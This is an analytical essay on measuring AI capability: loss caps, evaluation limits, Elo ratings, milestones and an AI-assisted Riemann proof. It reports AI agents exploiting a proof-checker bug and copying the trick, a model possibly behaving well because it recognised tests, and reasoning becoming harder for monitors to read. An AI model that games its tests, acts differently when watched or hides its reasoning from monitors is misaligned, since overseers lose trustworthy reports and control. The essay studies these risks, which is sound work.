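So Anthropic's pace may have risen, but by far less than a factor of seven. This fits gw's explanation fairly well. If that explanation is right, OpenAI's decline should slow once the backlog of improvements runs out. Pachocki expects the opposite, and says a similar wave of pretraining advances could come as soon as 2027.

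### Whether the break is an artefact

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

The choice of test data could cause this. Developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss on text in general. Ivanov tested this on open-weight models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, using web text, code and miscellaneous data from after the models' training. Losses on the three mixtures correlated strongly, which suggests that the choice of code matters less than Ord feared.

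But each of those mixtures combined three datasets, and losses on individual datasets didn't always agree as well. OpenAI's codebase is more like one dataset than a mixture. It may also contain a lot of code written by OpenAI's own models, which would be easier to predict for later models trained on similar output. An average can hide differences between datasets, so *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) measures prediction separately on 546 domains of English and code. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the same 13 models' losses on a few unrelated kinds of text.

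Changing the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, can also distort a curve. Suppose a model's total loss on a file is 200 units. If the tokenizer divides the file into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 0.80. If a tokenizer with longer tokens divides it into 200, the average is 1.00, even though the model predicts the file just as well.

OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means longer tokens and a higher loss per token. An uncorrected switch would therefore have hidden some progress in 2024, but it couldn't explain why loss fell so fast in 2026.

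### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. It also doesn't reflect the benefit of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), which OpenAI says doesn't reduce a model's perplexity.

Kaplan's main objection is that these gains are too large to leave out. 机器之心 gives the OpenAI figures that Kaplan used:

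| OpenAI model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. The three Claude Sonnet models each have a loss of 0.279, yet they score 130, 132.9 and 140.5.

The gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet was 10.5 points with no change in loss. Anthropic had another gain of exactly 10.5 points between its unreleased models of August and November 2026, and this time loss fell from 0.238 to 0.225. (Even if the AECI had perfectly equal steps, there would be no fixed rate for converting loss into capability.)

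Loss can also improve faster than general capability does. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, by METR's estimate, while the ECI has not sped up to a similar extent. Treating the sevenfold speedup in the fall of loss as a sevenfold speedup in general capability would therefore be a serious mistake.

Ivanov tried to measure how much models improve when loss stays the same. Using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year. This was about 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the rate for the best open-weight models, which improved by 13.3 points a year.

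That leaves 6.4 points a year connected with better prediction. Epoch AI found that the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier improved by 14 points a year after reasoning models arrived. The two estimates may agree partly by luck, because non-reasoning models also go through post-training. But both suggest that pretraining accounts for about half of recent progress, which would make loss an informative measure but a poor one to use alone.

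### Nobody knows which abilities appear at which loss

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well from the size of its training run, but predicting what the model will be able to do at that loss is much harder. According to Mowshowitz, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's graph.

Researchers have made some progress on a narrower version of the problem. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) finds that a simple formula relates the training budget directly to accuracy on several popular benchmarks, as long as the ratio of training data to model size stays fixed. But the formula requires an existing benchmark. It can't show that a model will start proving famous theorems at 0.76 if nobody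 has measured that ability in weaker models.

The link between 0.76 and groundbreaking mathematics is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI noticed it afterwards, in models that had also been through extensive reinforcement learning, which works particularly well for mathematics. A base model at 0.76 with the post-training methods of 2023 might not have proved anything new. Better post-training might also produce the next set of abilities before any model reaches 0.70.

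For the same reason, nobody can say what loss a superintelligence would have. A group of 30,000 experts has no loss on OpenAI's code. Even if researchers measured one by asking people to guess the next token, the result would mostly reflect a skill that people never practise.

### Loss as a shared limit

Laws that single out the most capable models have mostly identified them by training compute. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such rules assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, when companies were turning to other methods such as reasoning.

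Better algorithms are now a problem for these thresholds too. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Anthropic has called for a threshold of $10^{25}$. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls sixfold each year. At that rate, lowering a threshold tenfold offsets about 15 months of algorithmic progress.

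A limit on loss would avoid this because it applies to the result of pretraining rather than its cost. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal, laboratories would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each laboratory would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

A limit of 0.88 on OpenAI's scale, for example, would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov estimates that a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress, if the results for open-weight models carry over to the leading laboratories. They may not, especially because developers under a cap would put more effort into everything the cap doesn't cover. Ivanov adds that halving the speed would be better than doing nothing, and might even be the right amount of slowdown.

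The limit would also need a common scale. Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 don't show that Anthropic's model predicts better, because the companies use different test data and tokenizers. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would correct for the different tokenizers. A shared test set would be harder, since every laboratory would have to keep it out of training and none could test on its own private code. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models from the same developer, which would be enough to show whether each developer's progress is speeding up.

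### Making the number look worse

Developers normally want their scores to look good, but under a cap on loss they would want this one to look bad, which is easy to achieve. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its loss is infinite as soon as one appears in the text, yet it could be arbitrarily capable.

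机器之心 summarises Kaplan's list of subtler methods that could raise the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. A developer could change how it shrinks the training steps towards the end of pretraining, add other objectives alongside prediction, train the model to generate text by a method other than predicting the next token, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data.

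A developer could make pretraining loss worse without intending to cheat. Customers don't pay for pretraining loss, so a choice that worsens it does the developer almost no harm, and engineers would have a reason to prefer such choices. A developer has more to lose by making a model look weak on the ECI, because it must either sell a worse product or lie about its results, and an auditor is more likely to detect the lie.

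### The push toward reinforcement learning

Kaplan also argues that a cap on pretraining could make AI less safe, because laboratories would take smaller, cheaper base models and train them much harder with reinforcement learning, perhaps even slipping some ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise. If an environment rewards the wrong thing, intense training amplifies the resulting bad behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

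In support, Anthropic published misalignment scores for four models that went through post-training in the same batch. Lower is better, and the larger base models did better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary, and notes that Fable 5.2 also had the highest score for evaluation awareness, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests. The comparison also doesn't directly test Kaplan's worry, because it varies the size of the base model rather than the amount of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would train one base model with reinforcement learning for different lengths of time and see whether its behaviour got worse.

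Stronger pretraining also carries a safety risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. It also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become somewhat harder to follow. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. Kaplan accepts all this but expects monitoring models to improve too, and thinks capping pretraining but not reinforcement learning is the greater risk.

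That judgement may be right, but it is an argument against capping loss alone. Pachocki also mentions other measurements in his proposal, so the two companies' positions are closer than they sound in the exchange.

### Kaplan's combined measures

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and track other measures alongside it. 机器之心 lists a general index of capability after training (such as the ECI), internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, including how much of that work still involves people.

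Embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, would test the strongest internal models before release. After training such a model, a laboratory would also have to wait before using it to develop more capable AI. The evaluators matter a good deal here because most of these numbers exist only inside the companies.

Each refit of the ECI can change old scores, so an unchanged model could cross a limit set on the index. A limit set on loss doesn't have this problem. To prevent it, the laboratories would have to freeze one edition of the index, which would then gradually saturate.

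The measures will also sometimes rank models differently. Anthropic's unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but also a lower AECI (175.8 against 177.4). The cautious rule would be to stop at whichever limit a model reaches first. This would also remove much of the incentive to move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, since gains from either would count.

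## Measuring ability where no human can supply the answers

Nobody has to grade a model's predictions of text, because the next word is already on the page. But people wrote the page, and Genewein and colleagues expect comparisons with human performance, including loss on human writing, to stop separating AI systems once they are well above human level. (That isn't obvious for loss. Predicting the results of a scientific paper from its methods may take knowledge that the author lacked when planning the experiment.)

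Exam-style tests become unreliable sooner, because someone has to write the questions and recognise a right answer. A panel of doctors can mark a diagnosis they would have reached, but they may mark a better one wrong, so a system's score can fall because it improved.

Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. Developers need feedback that is quick, numerical and plentiful, that covers general ability rather than a few isolated tasks, and that still works above human level. Nobody knows how to build a practical test like that. They warn that without one, AI progress could stall, or systems could get better at exploiting bugs in their tests instead of doing the tasks. They call for benchmarks that don't saturate at expert level and need little human involvement. To get them, they suggest that developers could automate the writing of tests or set open-ended goals such as scientific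 progress, though feedback on such goals is slow and sparse.

### Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes seconds. When answers are this much easier to check than to find, a grader can test a solver far more capable than itself.

Formal proofs are the most important example. The system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program mechanically checks every step against the rules of logic. The program can check a proof that is far too long for any person to read.

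Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and the checker can have faults. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study by Paglieri and others in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Genewein and colleagues think AI could therefore help police such tests, but the objectors here had no power to stop the cheating.

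If one system solves a problem that another can't solve on the same budget, testers have good evidence that it is stronger at that kind of problem. If both fail, testers learn little, because the problem may be a conjecture that is false or has no proof. If both succeed, checking their answers doesn't show which system could have solved harder problems.

Testers also need a steady supply of hard problems. Genewein and colleagues suggest "setter-solver" tests, in which AI writes the problems for other AI. However, a setter could defeat the solver without being clever, by multiplying two secret 500-digit primes and asking for the factors.

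### Contests and Elo ratings

A contest needs only rules that decide who won, not an answer key. Chess engines have been better than every human for about two decades, and people can still rank them by letting them play each other.

The usual method is the Elo rating, which gives each player a number and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. If A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score is

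$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| A's lead in rating points | 0 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's expected score | 50% | 64% | 76% | 91% | 99% |

After each game, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the expected one. If the maximum change is 20 points, a player rated 200 points above the opponent gains about 5 for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. The expected result is calculated with the logistic curve used in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. The test gets harder whenever the opponents improve, so it doesn't rely on a fixed set of questions that could run out.

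Ratings are only relative, however. If every system in the pool improved equally, no rating would change, so measuring progress requires keeping old versions in the pool as opponents. Ratings also rely on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will beat C even more often. This can fail when A has a weakness that only C exploits.

Draws set a more basic limit, because a contest can also saturate when most games are drawn. Suppose engine A never loses to engine B, wins 20% of their games and draws the rest. Its score is 60%, which is worth about 70 rating points. If both engines improve until A wins only 2% and draws the rest, its score is 51% and its lead shrinks to 7 points, although it still never loses. The best engines are now in roughly this position, because chess is probably a draw with perfect play and they make very few losing mistakes.

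Tournament organisers get around this by starting games from lopsided positions and having each engine play them from both sides. This produces winners again, but it tests the engines on positions that neither would have allowed in a normal game.

Chess ratings also measure only chess. A contest of general ability would need many different games, and someone would have to decide how much each counts. Some chatbot leaderboards apply the same mathematics to a much wider range of tasks by asking people to vote for the better of two answers, but those rankings depend on the voters' ability to tell which answer is better.

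### Records with no fixed ceiling

Another approach is to pick a quantity that anyone can verify and see how far it can be improved. Two such records improved in the second half of 2026, both with AI's help, but the improvements are weaker evidence of AI's ability than their size suggests.

A security company published the RSA numbers as a challenge to codebreakers. Each is a large number made by multiplying two secret primes. The record for factoring one had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September with Cognition's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September with Claude.

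In bits, the record rose by 8%. The work involved rose much more. The best known method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, needs very roughly

$$e^{1.923\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}}$$

steps to factor a number $N$, which gives these estimates:

| Length of number | Factored | Work compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 2020 | 1 |
| 862 bits | 3 September 2026 | 2.6 times |
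| 896 bits | 19 September 2026 | 7 times |
| 1,024 bits | Not yet | 200 times |

Cheaper hardware could account for the whole sevenfold advance, since the 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar mentioned earlier compounds to about 14 times over six and a half years. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips and used machines that would otherwise have been idle. This took skilled engineering that people apparently hadn't found worth doing, but it didn't produce a better method of factoring numbers.

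The other record is the rank of an elliptic curve. The equation $y^2 = x^3 - 2$, for example, has the solution $x = 3$, $y = 5$. The tangent to the curve at that point leads to another solution in fractions, $x = 129/100$, $y = 383/1000$, and repeating steps like this gives infinitely many more. This curve has rank 1 because a single starting solution generates the rest. A curve of rank 32 has 32 independent starting solutions. Finding such a curve is very hard, but a computer can easily check that the 32 solutions satisfy the equation and are independent.

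Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, according to Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). Earlier progress was much slower, with the step from 28 to 29 taking 18 years. But the AI-assisted searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. It is also unclear how much harder each step is than the last, and mathematicians don't know whether ranks have a maximum, so the record may be close to one.

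Compression gives a more general record. The system has to write a short program that reproduces some data, and anyone can run the program and measure its length. There is no general way to calculate the shortest possible length, so usually nobody can tell whether a system has reached it. Genewein and colleagues list compression among their candidate tests for superintelligence.

A record depends on the people, hardware and earlier software behind it as well as the model, so testers who use one to rank models have to hold everything else fixed. METR does something like this with its Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. When METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, it relied mainly on this task and on information from Anthropic. Such a comparison is much better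 evidence about a model than a world record, though it covers only one kind of work.

### Laboratory experiments

For questions about the physical world, an experiment can give an answer that nobody knew in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models could design new proteins to attach to chosen target molecules. Laboratory tests showed evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

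No expert had to judge whether the designs looked sensible, so in principle a system's score could keep rising long after it understood proteins better than any biologist. But the 11% figure needs a comparison, because it would be remarkable if specialised design software managed 1% on the same targets and ordinary if it managed 20%. Specialised models also helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the result isn't due to GPT-6 alone.

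Experiments also distinguish poorly between similar systems. If one model's designs work 11% of the time and another's 14%, a laboratory would need to test nearly 1,000 designs from each for the gap to be twice its standard error. A faster model does not speed up the chemical reactions or cell growth these tests depend on. Binding is also only an early step towards a useful medicine, which takes years to test.

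### Consistency checks

Sometimes a tester can show that answers are wrong without knowing the right ones. If a system gives a 70% chance that something will happen by 2030 and a 60% chance that it will happen by 2035, at least one figure must be wrong. The size of the contradiction also gives a minimum for the error, so these two forecasts together must be off by at least ten points.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for contradictions in the outputs of a superhuman chess engine and of language models. The engine gave opposing evaluations to positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better again, and an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

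Consistency checks work at any level of ability, but they can only expose errors, not show that answers are correct. A forecaster that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question never contradicts itself on a question and its opposite, but its forecasts are useless. A better forecaster that occasionally contradicts itself would look worse, so counting contradictions is a poor way to rank systems. Developers could also train a model to be consistent without making it more accurate.

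### Work that none of these methods reaches

Much important work can't be scored using a checker, an opponent, a record or a quick experiment. Examples include deciding which research question is worth a year's effort and judging whether a philosophical argument succeeds. Testers have to rely on human judgement for such work, and AI has done much less well in recent tests of this kind.

METR's November 2026 report, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks of this kind. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America, summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of them useful. It also says that METR describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar is lower than usefulness.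 The comparison with earlier models does suggest improvement, but Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR probably used the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation dataset, which it had already used to test Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026). *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes 951 critiques of short position texts on subjects such as decision theory, ethics and AI safety. Experts rated each critique on criteria including how central the point it attacks is, how strong the attack is, and whether its claims are correct.

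The model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how far it is from the human rater. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the formula for critiques that are reasonably clear. Half of the penalty comes from the difference in the overall rating, a fifth from the difference in centrality multiplied by strength, and the rest from smaller items. Suppose the human gives a critique 0.6 overall, with centrality 0.8 and strength 0.5, and the model gives 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8. If they agree on everything else, the penalty is

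$$0.5 \times |0.8-0.6| + 0.2 \times |0.72-0.40| = 0.164$$

A perfect score requires exact agreement with the human rater. If the model were right about this critique and the rater wrong, the penalty would still be 0.164. The test can therefore show that a model is worse than people at judging arguments, but never that it is better, which is an example of the Evaluation Problem.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) acknowledge the same limit in *TASTE*, which tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, selected partly because the researchers felt strongly about them. A human researcher agrees with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of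 the time, while chance would give 50%.

With 92 pairs, the standard error on Fable 5's 60% is about five points, so its score is clearly below the human figure but only just distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026) and found that Astra scored below chance and other newer models scored near it. These results make it hard to believe that the newer models are much better judges than Fable 5, though they don't prove that the newer models are worse, because differences of this size can easily arise by luck.

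The models may disagree with the benchmark's labels because the models are right and the researchers are wrong. Suppose that a human researcher and the labels are each right 87% of the time and make their mistakes independently. They would then agree about 77% of the time, and a judge who was always right would score 87%. Superior judgement might therefore keep a model from a perfect score, but it can't explain a result near 50% unless the labels are almost worthless.

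*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later research papers as its answer key. Six models read the research literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the benchmark compares with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. An original idea would also fail to match, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave their lowest ratings to the AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that most were weaker. However, the experts were only predicting which ideas would succeed, and nobody tested the rejected ones.

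### Whether strength on checkable tasks carries over to judgement

One reason to expect strength on checkable tasks to carry over is that those tasks often require judgement themselves. A system searching for a long proof has to decide which approaches are promising long before a checker can confirm the result, which a mathematician would call taste. Benchmark scores in different fields tend to rise together, as the capability indexes showed. There are also direct signs of progress. *TasteVal* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 beat an expert baseline at designing AI experiments. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published.

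Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the outcome, and its gains seem to transfer incompletely even between checkable tasks. Epoch AI found no clear acceleration on WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark whose format hasn't been a focus of recent reinforcement learning, but had too little early data to be sure. In June, METR saw Claude Mythos 5 solve software tasks that every public model it had tested had failed, but choose poor measures of success on a more open-ended research task. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a similar pattern in ordinary use, where Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

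Genewein and colleagues raise a deeper version of this doubt, which they call the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already worked out. They suggest that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never reach general relativity, because it would lack ideas such as universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If so, fast progress on existing tests may reflect mastery of human knowledge and might not continue beyond it. The abstraction barrier is a hypothesis, and recent proofs by AI are some evidence against it, since at least some of them needed ideas that specialists didn't have.

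The evidence fits better if judgement is treated as more than one ability. *TasteVal* tests the design of experiments, which have a measurable result. Hall and Myers found that the same models that designed better studies mostly failed to choose better questions, a skill that no experiment can quickly score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) draws a similar line between "number-go-up" tasks, where progress shows in a single figure and AI can take over, and deciding which figures are worth raising, which people still have to do. Stronger models do seem better at judgements that a later measurement can confirm, but there is little sign so far that they are better at choosing what is worth doing.

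That could change quickly, and small tests scored by human preference might not detect the change. In a stronger version of TASTE, researchers would carry out both proposals in each pair and see which one taught them more. The 92 pairs would require up to 184 research projects, and someone would still have to judge what researchers had learned from each.

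## Choosing milestones and judging when they are reached

A milestone is a public event that people treat as a sign of progress, such as a computer beating the world chess champion. It either happens or it doesn't, so it carries less information than a continuous measure. AI could improve steadily for years between two milestones while seeming to make no progress.

Milestones concern things people cared about before AI could do them, so people can understand them without knowing what an ECI point is. Milestones such as proving a famous conjecture also don't depend on the units used to measure capability.

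### What makes a good milestone

People with opposite views about AI should be able to agree on whether a milestone has happened. "AGI" fails this test because people define it so differently. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* raises a similar problem with the "point of no return", the day on which people lose the ability to significantly reduce the risks from AI. They may lose it gradually, so there may be no such day.

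A milestone should also have no shortcut that lets a system pass without the capability being tested. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a recurring cycle in which someone proposes a test that seems to require intelligence, because nobody can see a mechanical way to pass it. A computer then passes, and people decide that its method wasn't intelligent. They are sometimes just raising the standard after a computer has met it, but in other cases they have learned that the test was easier than it looked.

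A milestone should bear directly on the question, and people should write down beforehand what they would conclude from reaching it. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 below 8%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more abrupt progress, put it above 16%. AI did reach that standard. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability, someone who had considered the two views equally likely should then have favoured his by at least two to one.

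A milestone helps to decide between two views only if it was more likely under one than the other, so an event that surprises both sides equally doesn't favour either.

The table applies the four tests to three candidates:

| Milestone | Clear resolution? | Cheap route? | Relevance to superintelligence | Inference fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI proves the Riemann hypothesis | Yes for the proof, no for AI's share of the work | None known | Indirect, since it covers one field | Partly: people called it a warning sign but rarely said of what |
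| AI can replace an AI company's whole coding staff | Only if a company tries it | Moving the hard parts into other people's jobs | Direct, since it could speed up AI research | Yes, in some published forecasts |
| World output grows 20% in a year | Yes, but months late | A rebound from a collapse | Shows AI's effects more than its ability | Partly: it would suggest that AI does much of the world's work |

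None of them passes every test. The second is the most informative about superintelligence and the hardest for an outsider to verify.

### Four earlier milestones

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Many people came to regard passing it as a sign of human-level intelligence. In a 2025 experiment, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen told GPT-4.5 to play a young, introverted person who knew internet slang, and judges took it for the human in 73% of five-minute conversations. Without that instruction, the figure was 36%. The best AI agents of the time had a time horizon of about an hour, so fooling a judge evidently didn't require the ability to do a day's work.

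In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer that could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

Go has far too many positions for that method, and strong players rely heavily on intuition. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best Go programs, guessed that a machine would need about another ten years to beat the top players. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in 2016. This victory implied more than Deep Blue's, because AlphaGo had learned much of its skill from practice, and a successor used the same approach to master chess as well. But all these games have fixed rules and allow unlimited practice. Such programs also had weaknesses within Go. In 2023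 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat a top program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting one that another program had found.

At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. They were language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary prose, so the result was better evidence of general ability than success at either board game. But language models still had large gaps in their abilities. GPT-5, released the following month, scored zero on long-term memory storage, one of the human abilities listed by Hendrycks and colleagues.

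People expected too much generality from AI successes in chess, Go and competition mathematics, mainly because they reasoned from human beings. Abilities that occur together in people, such as solving Olympiad problems, remembering what happened last week and learning a new job, need not occur together in AI. These domains are also unusually suitable for training because the result of each attempt is clear.

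### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function (the points where it equals zero) lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from some "trivial" ones. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays about as close to its expected value as possible.

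In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that an unreleased version of Claude had tried and failed to solve the Riemann hypothesis. The model did improve a related result by raising the share of zeros proven to be on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution.

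Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof less than fifteen weeks later, on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a timeline that starts with a related result from OpenAI on 6 October and ends on 16 November.

Maier (2026) outlines the argument in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*. It descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. Stepanov's method uses polynomials with repeated zeros (for example, $(x-1)^3$ has a triple zero at 1), which have no obvious equivalent for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repetition with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude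 suggested a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts.

Alpöge's own part was substantial. He planned to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also says he hasn't yet mastered large parts of the argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who distinguishes Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude from OpenAI's mathematical results from October, most of which came from a single prompt.

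It is therefore well established that a specialist working with AI proved the hypothesis, but not that AI could have done so alone. The August failure is weak evidence that the guidance mattered, because both the models and the available ideas may have changed by the autumn. A better test would give the same model to other number theorists and to someone with no training in the subject, and compare how far each got, though it would now need a different problem.

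### How mathematicians checked it

Alpöge published no paper. A prose version that he drafted with Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only Lean code, about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Eight days earlier, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had happened to publish four questions to ask about any such proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release:

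1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
3. Does it prove that statement, rather than a similar-looking one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
4. Could it rely on a bug in Lean? Lean's own checker and several others, written independently in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

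Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate set of checks at the University of Waterloo. These showed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and establishes a generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that passed the same kind of checks. At about 76,000 lines, it is more than 200 times shorter than the original, so the original's length is a poor measure of how hard the theorem was.

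Few milestones have been resolved so clearly. Alessandro Masullo had written a rival 940-page draft proof without AI, and Torres notes that it went online on the same day as Alpöge's, but within about eight hours readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

### What the 2026 proofs show about general capability

Hardly anyone expected the Riemann proof so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date had been in the 2040s in July and was 2035 just before the announcement. After the announcement, traders raised the chance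 of a resolution of P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from about 5% to over 50% in a week, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

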